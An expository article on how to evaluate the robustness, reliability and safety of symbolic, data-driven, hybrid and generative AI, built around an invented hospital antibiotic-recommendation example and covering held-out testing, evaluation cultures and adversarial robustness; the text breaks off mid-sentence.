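# Evaluating the robustness, reliability and safety of symbolic, data-driven, hybrid and generative AI

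## The four kinds of AI and the three properties

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means gathering evidence about how it behaves and judging whether that behaviour is good enough for a given use. The most familiar method, held-out testing, comes from machine learning. Developers train a model on some of their examples with known answers, then count how many of the rest it gets right. This score is informative for a program that sorts photographs or predicts a diagnosis.

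Measuring the share of correct answers does not suit many AI systems. Some follow rules that people wrote, some learn to act rather than to answer questions, and some write text for which no answer key exists. Even where the measure is suitable, it does not establish whether a system will keep working when conditions change (robustness), how often it will fail in service (reliability), or whether its failures will hurt anyone (safety). The evidence needed to assess these properties depends on how the system produces its behaviour.

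### Four ways of producing behaviour

An AI paradigm here means a family of systems that produce behaviour in the same way. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three paradigms (data-driven, knowledge-based and hybrid) and argues that assessment should differ between them. Generative AI needs its own class because it has since become important and is hard to test.

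Symbolic AI, also called knowledge-based AI, reasons over explicit rules, logic, constraints or search. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, chose antibiotics for serious infections by chaining together several hundred if–then rules drawn from specialists. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) uses the term "expert system" for this type of program.

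In data-driven AI, developers fit the system's behaviour to data. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned from labelled photographs to assign new ones to a thousand categories. Data-driven AI also includes clustering models, which group similar items without labels, and learned policies, which choose actions based on past trial and error. The nearest term in the ISO/IEC vocabulary is subsymbolic AI, and a note there contrasts its outputs, which carry a given probability of error, with the "declarative" outputs of symbolic systems. This contrast slightly overstates the reliability of symbolic systems, because a written rule can also be wrong even though it has no stated error rate.

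Hybrid AI combines learned components with symbolic reasoning or other prior knowledge, such as physics. NeuralGCM, a weather and climate model from Google researchers, solves equations for the large-scale motion of the atmosphere and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation. Neurosymbolic AI, which combines learning with symbolic reasoning, is the main kind of hybrid, and researchers have proposed several taxonomies of it.

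Generative AI consists of learned models that produce open-ended content, such as text, code or images, and the agents developers build on them. ChatGPT is the best-known example. ISO/IEC's draft *Amendment 1: Generative AI* (2025) defines a generative system as one whose aim is to generate new content, and defines a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, as a machine learning model.

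The classes overlap. A language model and AlexNet both learned from data, but they are in separate classes because their outputs differ. A classifier such as AlexNet picks from a fixed list, so an evaluator can write down the right answer beforehand. A language model asked for a discharge letter could give many acceptable answers. The draft amendment also notes that language models can do classification, and one that may return only "spam" or "not spam" is a classifier for testing purposes.

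### Techniques, artefacts and the gaps in safety research

Setting generative AI apart by its outputs mixes how a system works with what sort of system it is. In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020) object to similar mixing in earlier accounts and separate techniques from artefacts. A technique is a method or algorithm, such as a neural network, reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) or a SAT solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). An artefact is a kind of system that people build with techniques. Examples include the "estimator", which maps an input to an estimate, as a diagnostic model does; the "extractor", which searches a knowledge base, as an expert system does; and the "dialoguer", which holds a conversation.

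Separating the technique from the artefact matters for safety because the hazard occurs in the artefact, while its causes may lie in the technique. A classifier built as a deep neural network is much harder to interpret than one built as a small decision tree over the original attributes. The artefact can matter as much as the technique. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some self-driving accidents happened because people treated a driver aid as an autonomous agent.

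They then examined how safety research was spread over both dimensions. They took fourteen categories of technique from earlier bibliometric work and developed ten categories of artefact through a Delphi-style procedure, in which researchers made independent proposals and revised them until they converged. They drew their documents from AI Topics, an archive kept by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. This gave them about 111,000 items, including about 11,000 research papers; most of the rest were media coverage. Filtering on more than a hundred safety-related terms left about 21,000 items, of which only 1,500 were research papers. They then sorted safety concerns into 22 groups and counted how many research papers from 2010 to 2018 mentioned each pairing of a concern with a technique or an artefact.

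By these counts, safety research lags behind AI research as a whole. Knowledge representation and reasoning, the technique behind expert systems, peaked in AI research overall in the mid-1980s and in safety papers in the early 1990s. Agents rose to prominence in the late 1990s and peaked in the safety literature a few years later. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues put the delay at roughly five years and conclude that safety research follows the dominant paradigm and neglects the others.

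Some pairings of AI techniques and safety concerns were neglected. Reliability and robustness was by far the most discussed concern and was linked to many techniques. Narrower concerns were linked to a single technique. Adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts an input to make a model err, appeared only with neural networks, and value alignment appeared only with reinforcement learning. Probabilistic and evolutionary methods had few links to any safety concern. Reinforcement learning had no links to safe exploration and side effects, which is surprising because a system that learns by trial and error could cause damage while it learns.

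These figures count words that occur together, so they should be treated with some caution. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspect that the archive misses the venues where safe reinforcement learning appears. They were also surprised to find "problem shift", the difficulty of coping with a new context, tied mainly to knowledge representation. Their category merges a machine-learning term (distributional shift) with a symbolic one (belief revision), which probably explains much of this result. The data end before language models became mass products, so the gaps are those of the 2010s. The counts have aged less well than the paper's recommendation that a safety study should state which concerns, artefacts and techniques it covers and which it leaves out.

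### Three borderline cases

A decision tree is a branching series of questions (is the patient over 65? is the temperature above 38.5 °C?) that ends in an answer. When an algorithm derives the questions from data, the result reads like rules a person might have written. Published classifications differ on whether this is symbolic AI or machine learning. The ISO/IEC vocabulary lists decision trees under machine learning, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues group them with rule learning as "declarative machine learning". An example sentence in the *symbolic AI* entry of Loterre, a French terminology service, lists rule-induction algorithms among the tools of symbolic AI. If a system is classified by where its behaviour came from, a learned tree is data-driven. Its readable form still helps the evaluator, because a specialist can go through the paths and remove an absurd one. But the evaluator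 needs data to check whether a threshold of 38.5 °C, which happened to suit last year's patients, suits next year's.

Game engines such as DeepMind's AlphaZero combine a neural network, which proposes moves and rates positions, with a tree search that plays out the consequences. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues put Monte Carlo search, the kind used here, in the same category as SAT solvers and put neural networks in another, so the engine is a hybrid by their list of techniques, as it is by Mattioli and colleagues' definition. The program encodes the rules of the game exactly, which excludes illegal moves. But being a hybrid does not give the engine proof that the move it selects is good, because the search samples a small part of the possible continuations and relies on the network's ratings for the rest.

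The hardest case is a language model that calls a solver. Suppose a user describes a staff rota in plain words, the model translates the description into logical constraints, a SAT solver finds a rota that satisfies them, and the model writes up the result. The rota the user receives can be wrong even if the solver works correctly, because the model may have dropped a constraint in translation or misreported the solution. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of language models equipped with tools and memory, argue that trustworthiness has to be assessed for the system as a whole, since a small error early in a chain of steps can grow into a serious one. The system is a hybrid because it combines a language model with a solver. It is best classed as generative if the model decides when to call the solver and writes what the user reads, and as a plain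 hybrid if the solver's output reaches the user unchanged. In either case the evaluator has to check the translation and the solver, and also the write-up if the model produces one.

### One task, four versions

A hospital example, with invented details and figures, illustrates the differences. An adult patient probably has a bacterial infection, and laboratory cultures will take two days. A program receives the patient's record and must recommend one of eight antibiotics or refer the case to a doctor. The hospital could have the program built in four ways.

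| Version | Class | Source of its behaviour | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule base | Symbolic | 300 if–then rules that specialists wrote | One of eight drugs, or a referral |
| Classifier | Data-driven | 20,000 past cases, each with the drug that the treating doctor prescribed | A score for each of the eight drugs; the highest wins |
| Classifier with rule checks | Hybrid | The same classifier, plus 40 rules on allergies, kidney function and drug interactions | The highest-scoring drug that passes the checks, or a referral |
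| Language model | Generative | Training on text at large, plus the hospital's written instructions | A recommendation in prose with reasons, a question, or a referral |

Suppose a 70-year-old woman with pneumonia once had a severe reaction to penicillin, but a nurse recorded it only in the free-text notes and left the allergy field empty. The rule base has a correct rule against giving penicillins to allergic patients, but the rule never fires because the field is empty. The classifier receives only the structured fields, so the allergy cannot influence its scores, and the added checks use the same empty field. The language model reads the notes, so it may recommend a safe drug and explain why, but it may overlook the allergy on another run with the same record.

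The four versions are also different kinds of artefact. In the scheme of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, an expert system is an extractor, a diagnostic model is an estimator and a healthcare assistant is a dialoguer. A doctor may give more weight to a fluent paragraph than to a drug code, so comparing only which drug each program names leaves out how the form of the output may affect the doctor's decision.

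### Robustness, reliability and safety

Robustness is how far a system keeps its required behaviour when its inputs or conditions change in a specified way. Specifying the change is the most important part of this definition, but published definitions tend to omit it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising, defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance under "a variety of circumstances". ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) requires this under "any circumstances", which no test could establish, although the workflow in the same document begins by stating the robustness goals. Another ISO/IEC standard, as quoted by the software quality site arc42, replaces "performance" with "functional correctness" because software engineers usually take performance to mean speed.

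An older definition in *Robustness (glossary)*, from the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, differs more deeply. It concerns whether a system functions *correctly* under invalid inputs or stressful conditions, while the newer definitions concern only whether it maintains its usual level of performance. The sources also disagree about deliberate attacks. The ISO/IEC report on neural networks treats adversarial examples as a matter of robustness, while NIST covers adversarial use mainly under security and resilience.

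Reliability is the probability or consistency with which a system performs its function under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. Sources define it differently. NIST adopts a definition that requires performance "without failure" for a given interval. Another standard, quoted on a page from the research organisation Fraunhofer, defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results, with no mention of time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses reliability as an umbrella term. It divides the reliability of AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools, into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, whereas NIST lists safety as a separate characteristic. The paper still leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and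 does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

Safety is the absence of unacceptable risk of harm from the system in its setting. NIST words its definition more strictly: under defined conditions, a system should not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Rabanser and colleagues use the word narrowly, for limits on how much damage an agent's failures do. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, covers only failures of design, specification or behaviour. It excludes malicious and careless use, which the same group's 2020 mapping includes. A claim that a system is safe therefore means little unless the harms it covers are named.

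In practice, a system can have one of the three properties and lack another. A faulty classifier might recommend amoxicillin, a penicillin, to every patient, allergic or not. Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, and they calculate outcome consistency for each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An allergic patient gets the wrong drug on every run, so *p* = 0 and the score is a perfect 1, the same as for a patient whom the program always treats correctly. A program that succeeds on half its runs scores 0. The faulty classifier is therefore entirely consistent but harmful. Whether it is also reliable depends on the function that the hospital specified. If the function is to name a suitable drug, the classifier fails for every allergic patient. If the function is only to name a drug active against the likely bacterium,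 the classifier could succeed on every use and still put allergic patients in intensive care.

Suppose the hybrid version has very cautious checks and refers 60 of every 100 patients to a doctor. This harms nobody while a doctor is available. A program that declined every case could even get a perfect score on a metric that counts the share of tasks without a violated constraint. But the hybrid version is unreliable at recommending antibiotics. On a night shift without a doctor, the same software is also unsafe, because each referral delays treatment for someone who may have sepsis. Mattioli and colleagues make the general point that a system should not stop working when the lack of an output creates a risk.

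A high robustness score can also mislead. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a ceiling of 1. A classifier that names a suitable drug in 55 of 100 ordinary cases, and still in 55 after testers add small random errors to the laboratory values, scores 1. A second classifier that falls from 90 to 81 scores 0.9, but it is the better choice because it is right more often in both conditions. The first would not count as robust at all under the older definition, which requires correct functioning.

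### The basic terms of evaluation

Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks that it meets the real need. In ISO/IEC's wording for neural networks, verification confirms that "specified requirements" are fulfilled, and validation confirms that the requirements for a specific intended use are fulfilled. The rule base could pass verification, with all 300 rules working as written, and fail validation because nurses record allergies in the notes. In machine learning, "validation data" means the examples that developers use to compare candidate models before the final test, and good results on them do not validate the system in the engineering sense.

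A test oracle is the means of deciding whether an output is correct. It may be a label, a specification, a proof checker, a human or another model. For the antibiotic classifier, the oracle is the drug that the treating doctor prescribed, which is sometimes the wrong one. Such labels are usually called "ground truth", but according to the ISO/IEC vocabulary they do not always match the real-world value. The language model's prose has no label to compare it with, so a specialist or a second model has to judge it.

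An operational profile is the range of situations a system meets in use, with their frequencies. Reliability cannot be stated without one. A manual from the vendor Squoring takes its definition of software reliability from an international standard. Under that definition, the probability of failure depends on the system's inputs and use as well as its faults, because the inputs determine whether a fault is triggered. Suppose the classifier fails for 2% of patients with healthy kidneys and 20% of those with kidney disease. On a general ward, where 5% have kidney disease, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 2.9%. On a kidney ward, where 60% do, it is 12.8%. If failures are independent, the chance of classifying ten patients without a failure is (1 − 0.029)¹⁰, or about 75%, on the general ward and about 25% on the kidney ward.

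An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a property such as safety in a stated setting. For the hybrid version, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe for adults on the general ward while a doctor is on duty. Narrower claims would support this one, each with its own kind of evidence: a proof or exhaustive test that the checks block every listed combination of drug and allergy, a measured error rate for the classifier on patients like those on the ward, and a trial showing that staff act on referrals in time. The argument also needs the claim that the allergy field is complete. An audit of the records would refute that claim as soon as it found one patient whose reaction to penicillin appears only in the notes.

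## What held-out testing assumes, and where the assumptions fail

The assurance case for the hybrid antibiotic program needs a measured error rate for the classifier, and such rates usually come from held-out testing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the method's dominance to the late 1980s. After years of funding AI projects that promised general vision or translation and did not deliver, DARPA, the US defence research agency, turned to narrower problems, with shared training data and scoring on data that the developers had not seen. The change also helped move the field from symbolic AI to machine learning, which suits held-out testing and developed alongside it.

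### From a split to an interval

Suppose the hospital has 30,000 past cases. It splits them at random into 20,000 for training and 10,000 for the test. Developers fit the classifier to the training cases in any way they like. They then run the finished classifier on the test cases and score each output against the drug on record, and the average of these scores is the result. In symbols, the error rate on *n* test cases is

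R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the classifier, xᵢ is a patient's record, yᵢ is the recorded drug, and ℓ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Accuracy is 1 minus this error rate. R̂ is an estimate of the expected error, which is the average over the whole population that the test cases came from.

If 9,900 of the 10,000 outputs match, the estimated accuracy is 99%. Its uncertainty can be calculated with the formulas in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The standard error is √(0.99 × 0.01 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 98.8% to 99.2%. If the hospital drew many test sets of this size and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

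The formula relies on an approximation that needs a large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred test items. With 99 correct answers out of 100, the interval runs from 97% to an impossible 101%. With 100 out of 100, it has zero width, which implies that there is no uncertainty about the true accuracy. Other intervals avoid these problems, but very rare failures remain hard to measure with any of them.

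Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify inferring the expected error from the test score: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. A hospital that acts on the 99% also assumes that its patients come from that distribution, that the recorded drugs are right, and that an average is the number it needs.

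### Premises about the test items

Held-out testing treats the test items as independent draws from the conditions of use. Independence fails whenever items come in groups. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 groups of text. For one Anthropic model, the ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and a version that allows for the grouping gave 1.34. If the hospital's 10,000 test cases came from 2,000 patients with five visits each, and the classifier was either right on all of a patient's visits or wrong on all of them, the test would be only as informative as 2,000 independent cases, and the margin would grow from 0.2 to 0.4 points.

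Matching the test data to the conditions of use is harder, and the confidence interval doesn't account for a mismatch because it covers only random sampling error. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a check on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Researchers built a new test set by imitating the original procedure, and the models did about 11% to 14% worse on it. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were assembled. A hospital that moves its classifier to another ward should expect larger differences between the test data and the data from the new ward.

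Generative AI breaks this premise most clearly because its range of uses is open-ended. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that developers often make these systems deliberately versatile and leave their purpose underspecified. The hospital might install its language model to recommend antibiotics and find a month later that nurses use it to draft letters to patients. Nobody could have sampled those requests in advance. A particular deployment does have an operational profile, even if the model itself does not, so the hospital can log its requests and test a random sample of them. This works once the deployment's use has settled down, but the results come too late to inform the decision to install the model.

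The test items must also be new to the system. In *Assessing artificial intelligence capabilities*, Avrin draws on the work of France's national metrology laboratory, which has run more than 950 AI evaluations since 2008. He insists that test data stay unknown even for systems that do not learn, because developers can tune a system to test data they have seen. The specialists who write the hospital's rule base, for example, could add a rule for each test case it got wrong.

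Repeated use of a test set gradually makes its scores less reliable. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, notes that if developers keep choosing the model with the lowest test error, that error will understate the true one. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), if developers choose *k* models without reference to the *n* test items, the scores differ from their true values by an amount on the order of √(log k / n). If developers use earlier scores to design later models, this difference can reach the order of √(k/n). With 100 models and 10,000 items, the two figures are about 2 and 10 percentage points, ignoring constant factors.

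In practice the damage has been much smaller than the theory allows. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites an analysis of competitions on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, that found no significant overfitting of this kind in classification. The ImageNet check also found a narrower gap between scores on the old and new test sets for more recent models, although years of tuning to the old set should have widened it. The models also kept the same order. This evidence is reassuring about classifiers with a known training set, but it applies poorly to generative AI, which now breaks the premise most clearly. Language models train on large parts of the internet, so an evaluator may not know whether the training data included the test, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* points out. *Benchmark Inflation*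 (2024) estimates the effect by building an equivalent test set afterwards and comparing scores.

Finally, held-out testing assumes that the system does not influence its own later inputs. This is true of a classifier whose answer about one patient has no effect on the next record in the file, but not of a learned policy that sets a patient's dose each morning. If the policy sets Monday's dose too low, the patient is sicker on Tuesday, and the hospital's old records may contain nobody in that condition. Avrin accordingly ranks datasets last, behind simulators and physical testbeds, for testing systems in a closed loop with their surroundings. Evaluators can count a whole course of treatment as a single test item, since separate patients' courses can be independent even though the days within each are not. But they then need a simulator or a trial, because a file of past cases cannot respond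 to the policy's choices.

### Premises about the answers

Held-out testing assumes that each input has a correct answer, fixed beforehand. This is doubtful even for photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label. The ImageNet competition allowed for this by accepting a prediction if any of the model's five guesses matched the label, but this led to odd results. If a picture was labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model that guessed miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan would score full marks. A model that guessed two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would score nothing, even if the picture showed a dog on a street.

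Generative AI makes the difficulty widespread. In workshop slides titled *Learning Machines and measurement-related issues* (2024), Giordani, Mari and Wilson sort learning systems by how well anyone can define what a test should measure. They consider this problem solved, or at least well known, for classifiers. For systems that write a single answer, such as a translation, they call it partially solved and hard, like marking essays. They call it unsolved for conversation, which they compare to an oral examination. If specialists grade the replies, their average grade is as legitimate a statistic as the share of replies that match an answer key. Its usefulness depends on whether the graders agree with one another and whether they are right. Automated graders also have faults.

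Held-out testing also assumes that an average over test cases is a meaningful summary, and this assumption fails most clearly for symbolic AI. Suppose one of the hospital's 300 rules has a reversed inequality, so that it clears a kidney-damaging drug for patients with kidney failure. If 10 of the 10,000 test cases trigger the rule, the mistake lowers the score by only a tenth of a percentage point. But the rule will fail for every such patient, and a specialist could have found the error by reading the rule, then corrected it. An average means even less for a program that proves theorems, because in classical logic a single proved contradiction is enough to derive any statement.

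The loss ℓ can also take values other than 0 and 1. The hospital could count a potentially fatal error as heavily as 1,000 ordinary ones and average the result. This accounts for differences in severity in principle, provided that people can agree on the weights, but a few cases then dominate the average. A classifier with 100 ordinary errors in 10,000 cases has an average loss of 0.01. One additional potentially fatal error raises it to 0.11, so the score can change elevenfold depending on whether the sample happens to include a single such case.

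Held-out testing also counts a correct output as a success however the system reached it. The problem is clearest in hybrid AI. For example, a learned component might read scanned charts and pass its findings to a set of rules. If it mistakes signs of kidney disease for a penicillin allergy, the recommendation will still be right when both findings rule out the same drug, but a doctor who reads the stated reason will be misinformed. The measured accuracy will hold if future patients resemble those in the test and nothing else changes. It no longer applies once the hospital revises a rule or uses the chart reader in another program.

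### Valid statistics for any black box

A strong reply to this whole list is that the three conditions in Freiesleben and Zezulka all concern the test data. They don't depend on what is inside the system, or on whether it was trained for the task. The hospital could draw 1,000 patients at random from the ward, run any of its four programs on their records, and ask a panel of specialists to judge each recommendation without knowing which program made it. If the panel accepts 940, the program's acceptance rate is 94%, plus or minus 1.5 points. The calculation is the same for rules, a neural network or a language model. The language model may answer differently on another run, but this doesn't invalidate the calculation, because a single run per patient samples that variation along with the patients.

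With a random sample, an evaluator can estimate how often the system fails across the population without inferring how it would behave for any particular untested patient. Random sampling therefore also avoids a problem that Avrin raises. He argues that AI behaviour is too irregular for an evaluator to test a few points and infer what happens between them, as a driving examiner does with a human in under an hour. This is a serious problem for tests at hand-picked points.

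When held-out testing fails, the cause is usually the sampling, the oracle or the choice of quantity to measure, rather than the statistics. The sample may be flawed because the items came in groups or from the wrong ward, or because the developers had seen them. The oracle may be wrong, as when the recorded drug was a poor choice. A sound estimate may also measure the wrong quantity, since an overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate among patients with kidney disease. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the step from a score to a decision as a separate inference. They require the decision rule to reflect the benefits and drawbacks of acting, treat subgroups fairly and avoid harmful effects on the wider system, none of which a confidence interval can establish.

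The reply shows that every class of AI can be tested statistically, but not that sampling always gives the best evidence. For example, an exhaustive test of the hybrid program's 40 rules shows whether they are correct for every combination they list, which no random sample could do.

### Six cultures of evaluation

Evaluators already collect many kinds of evidence but seldom combine them. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) examined more than 125 papers and recorded the goals, methods and people behind each one. They found six groups, which they call evaluation paradigms. "Evaluation cultures" is a safer name, because the groups are ways of testing AI and don't match one-to-one with the symbolic, data-driven, hybrid and generative approaches to building it.

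| Evaluation culture | What evaluators want to know | Typical method | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Which system performs best | Average score on a standard set of tasks | 57% |
| Exploratory | Whether a hypothesis about a system's behaviour holds | Tasks designed to exclude other explanations | 14% |
| Construct-oriented | How much of an underlying ability a system has | Statistical models, often from psychology, that link answers to abilities | 12% |
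| Evals | Whether a system can do harm | Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour | 10% |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | What limits a system's failures stay within | Worst-case tests and formal guarantees | 8% |
| Real-world impact | What changes when people use a system | Trials with human participants | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a few papers belong to two groups.

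Held-out testing belongs to benchmarking, and results from other evaluation cultures can be mistaken for benchmark scores. Suppose a red team gets the hospital's language model to recommend penicillin to an allergic patient in 30 of 100 attempts. This proves that the failure is possible, but not that it happens 30% of the time on the ward, because the red team chose its prompts to provoke failures. Burden and colleagues stress that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the model is safe. A real-world trial might measure how well doctors prescribe with the program's help, which depends on the doctors as well as the program.

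The six cultures nevertheless tend to study different kinds of system. In the survey, benchmarking covers almost everything, while evals and exploratory studies deal almost exclusively with language models. TEVV, which borrows from formal software verification, appears mostly with reinforcement learning and applications such as self-driving cars. Burden and colleagues link these differences to the particular developments in AI that prompted each culture, and they consider them a missed opportunity. None of the six cultures focuses mainly on rule-based systems.

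The percentages are only a rough guide. Burden and colleagues chose the papers themselves, favoured those from the last five years and acknowledge that benchmarking may be overrepresented. They also left out research that explains a system's inner workings, so the survey covers few of the methods most relevant to checking whether a correct output had a sound basis.

### The case for an evaluation science

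Weidinger and colleagues think that generative AI needs an evaluation science, not just a wider choice of tests. People use scores from fixed benchmarks to decide whether to release a model, whether a city should buy it and how to regulate it, but the scores are a poor guide to what happens in use. An evaluation science would have theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results and carry over to new settings, and regular revision of both. Three features of generative systems make this hard: their open-ended purpose, their variable outputs, and the relationships that users may form with them over months. Weidinger and colleagues accept black-box testing and want more of it done in realistic settings.

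The first lesson Weidinger and colleagues draw from other fields is that measurements must track real risks, both before and after release. Drug developers run staged trials, but some side effects appear only in wide use. For example, reports to a US vaccine database helped reveal cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. AI evaluation has few comparable practices. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review which found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system.

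Evaluators also have to improve their measures as they use them. Early thermometers gave different readings, and physicists learned more about temperature by trying to reconcile them. Similarly, AI evaluators could start with a benchmark that checks whether generated code runs. If monitoring then showed that users often misunderstood working code and misapplied it, evaluators could add a test of how readable the code is.

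The last lesson is that evaluation needs money and institutional support. In 2022, running Stanford's HELM, a broad set of language model tests, on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. Researchers could run older language benchmarks on a laptop within a few hours. Weidinger and colleagues call for shared tools and lasting investment, and cite the US agencies that test drugs and cars as examples.

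This argument relies on an analogy and has no experimental support. The analogy is also imperfect, because a company can replace a language model overnight, whereas an approved drug keeps the same chemical formula, so reports about it accumulate over the years. Incidents that a hospital reported last spring may concern a model version that nobody runs any more. Monitoring would have to record which version produced each output, and evaluators would have to work out how much of the old evidence still applies to the new version.

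## Supervised models: the case the methods were built for

Evaluators of supervised models can build on held-out testing with more specialised methods. These methods estimate how well a model performs on altered inputs, how closely its confidence matches its success rate, and the lowest failure rate a test can rule out.

The antibiotic classifier can illustrate most of them. Suppose a panel of specialists reviews its recommendations for 1,000 patients chosen at random from the general ward and accepts 971. The classifier fails for the other 29, who are 19 of the 950 patients with healthy kidneys (2%) and 10 of the 50 with kidney disease (20%).

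### Robustness to noise, shift and attack

A natural corruption degrades an input unintentionally, as when a camera vibrates or a laboratory analyser adds noise to a blood result. A distribution shift changes which inputs arrive, or which answers are right for them, although each input may look normal. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that someone chooses because it makes the model fail.

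Awadid and Robert's *On Assessing ML Model Robustness* describes a procedure for testing robustness to corruption. It comes from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI. The requirement must state the largest tolerable change in the model's behaviour for a given intensity of perturbation. Engineers then perturb the test data, run the model and compare the result with its ordinary performance. The programme's tools link many perturbations to a physical cause, such as blur to camera vibration and missing pixels to a failing sensor. For the hospital, the requirement might be that errors of up to 5% in blood results reduce the classifier's share of suitable recommendations by no more than one percentage point.

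If the model narrowly misses its target, the procedure lets engineers reduce the perturbation until the model passes, which shows how much noise it can tolerate. But if the hospital's analyser has errors of 5%, a pass at 3% doesn't meet the hospital's need.

Evaluators can test for distribution shift by setting aside a whole ward, hospital or later year instead of a random sample of cases. They first have to decide where the model is meant to work. Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues point out in *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* that many AI prototypes lack a defined operating domain, or define it only as what the training data covered. Some shifts also change the correct answer. If local bacteria become resistant to a drug, a classifier that keeps recommending it is stable but wrong, and only testing on recent cases will reveal the problem.

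### Bounding the worst case

Random noise seldom finds the most damaging change, so adversarial robustness needs a stricter measure. Worst-case accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right under every change in a stated set S:

A(S) = (1/n) Σ min over δ in S of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

Here δ is the change to the input, and the bracketed term is 1 if the model's answer is still correct and 0 otherwise. The case counts as a failure if any change in S produces a wrong answer. For images, S is often a norm ball, the set of all changes up to a given size. A common limit for each pixel value is 8/255 of its full range, a change people can barely see.

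Nobody can try every change in S, so evaluators search for one that makes the model fail. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a small random change and calculates which way to adjust each pixel to increase the model's error most. It takes a step that way, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that case, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the search was poor. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The share of cases with a valid proof of correctness is a lower bound, because no attack within S can succeed on them.

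Suppose the hospital defines S as all errors of up to 5% in the blood results. An attack finds a damaging change for 41 of the 971 patients with a suitable recommendation, and a prover shows that 900 others are safe. Worst-case accuracy on these 1,000 patients then lies between 90% and 93%, because the other 30 cases are unresolved.

The upper bound can be very loose if the attack is weak. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, addresses this by running AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on every model. In an early edition of the leaderboard, published in *RobustBench: a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, an ordinary image classifier's accuracy fell from 94.78% to 0.00% under attack, and four published defences scored below 2%.

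The most robust models have improved greatly since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the leaders on each of RobustBench's four tracks:

| Image set | Largest change allowed | Leading model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 per pixel value | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total (Euclidean distance) | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
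| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per pixel value | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 per pixel value | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

These are large models for the task. WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters, the 94-layer version has more, and Swin-L has about 200 million. The newest entries on the leaderboard date from 2024, so the table may understate what is now possible.

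Robust models also make more mistakes on unaltered images. Bunzel compared them with ordinary models of the same architecture and found that their accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the first CIFAR-10 track and 8.5 on ImageNet. Whether robustness is worth this loss depends on the threat. A hospital with no plausible attacker would be accepting more everyday errors in return for protection it may not need.

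Larger models are unlikely to close the rest of the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and extrapolated that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips.

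### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing provides a lower bound even for large networks. The evaluator adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. This vote defines a new, smoothed classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that its answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

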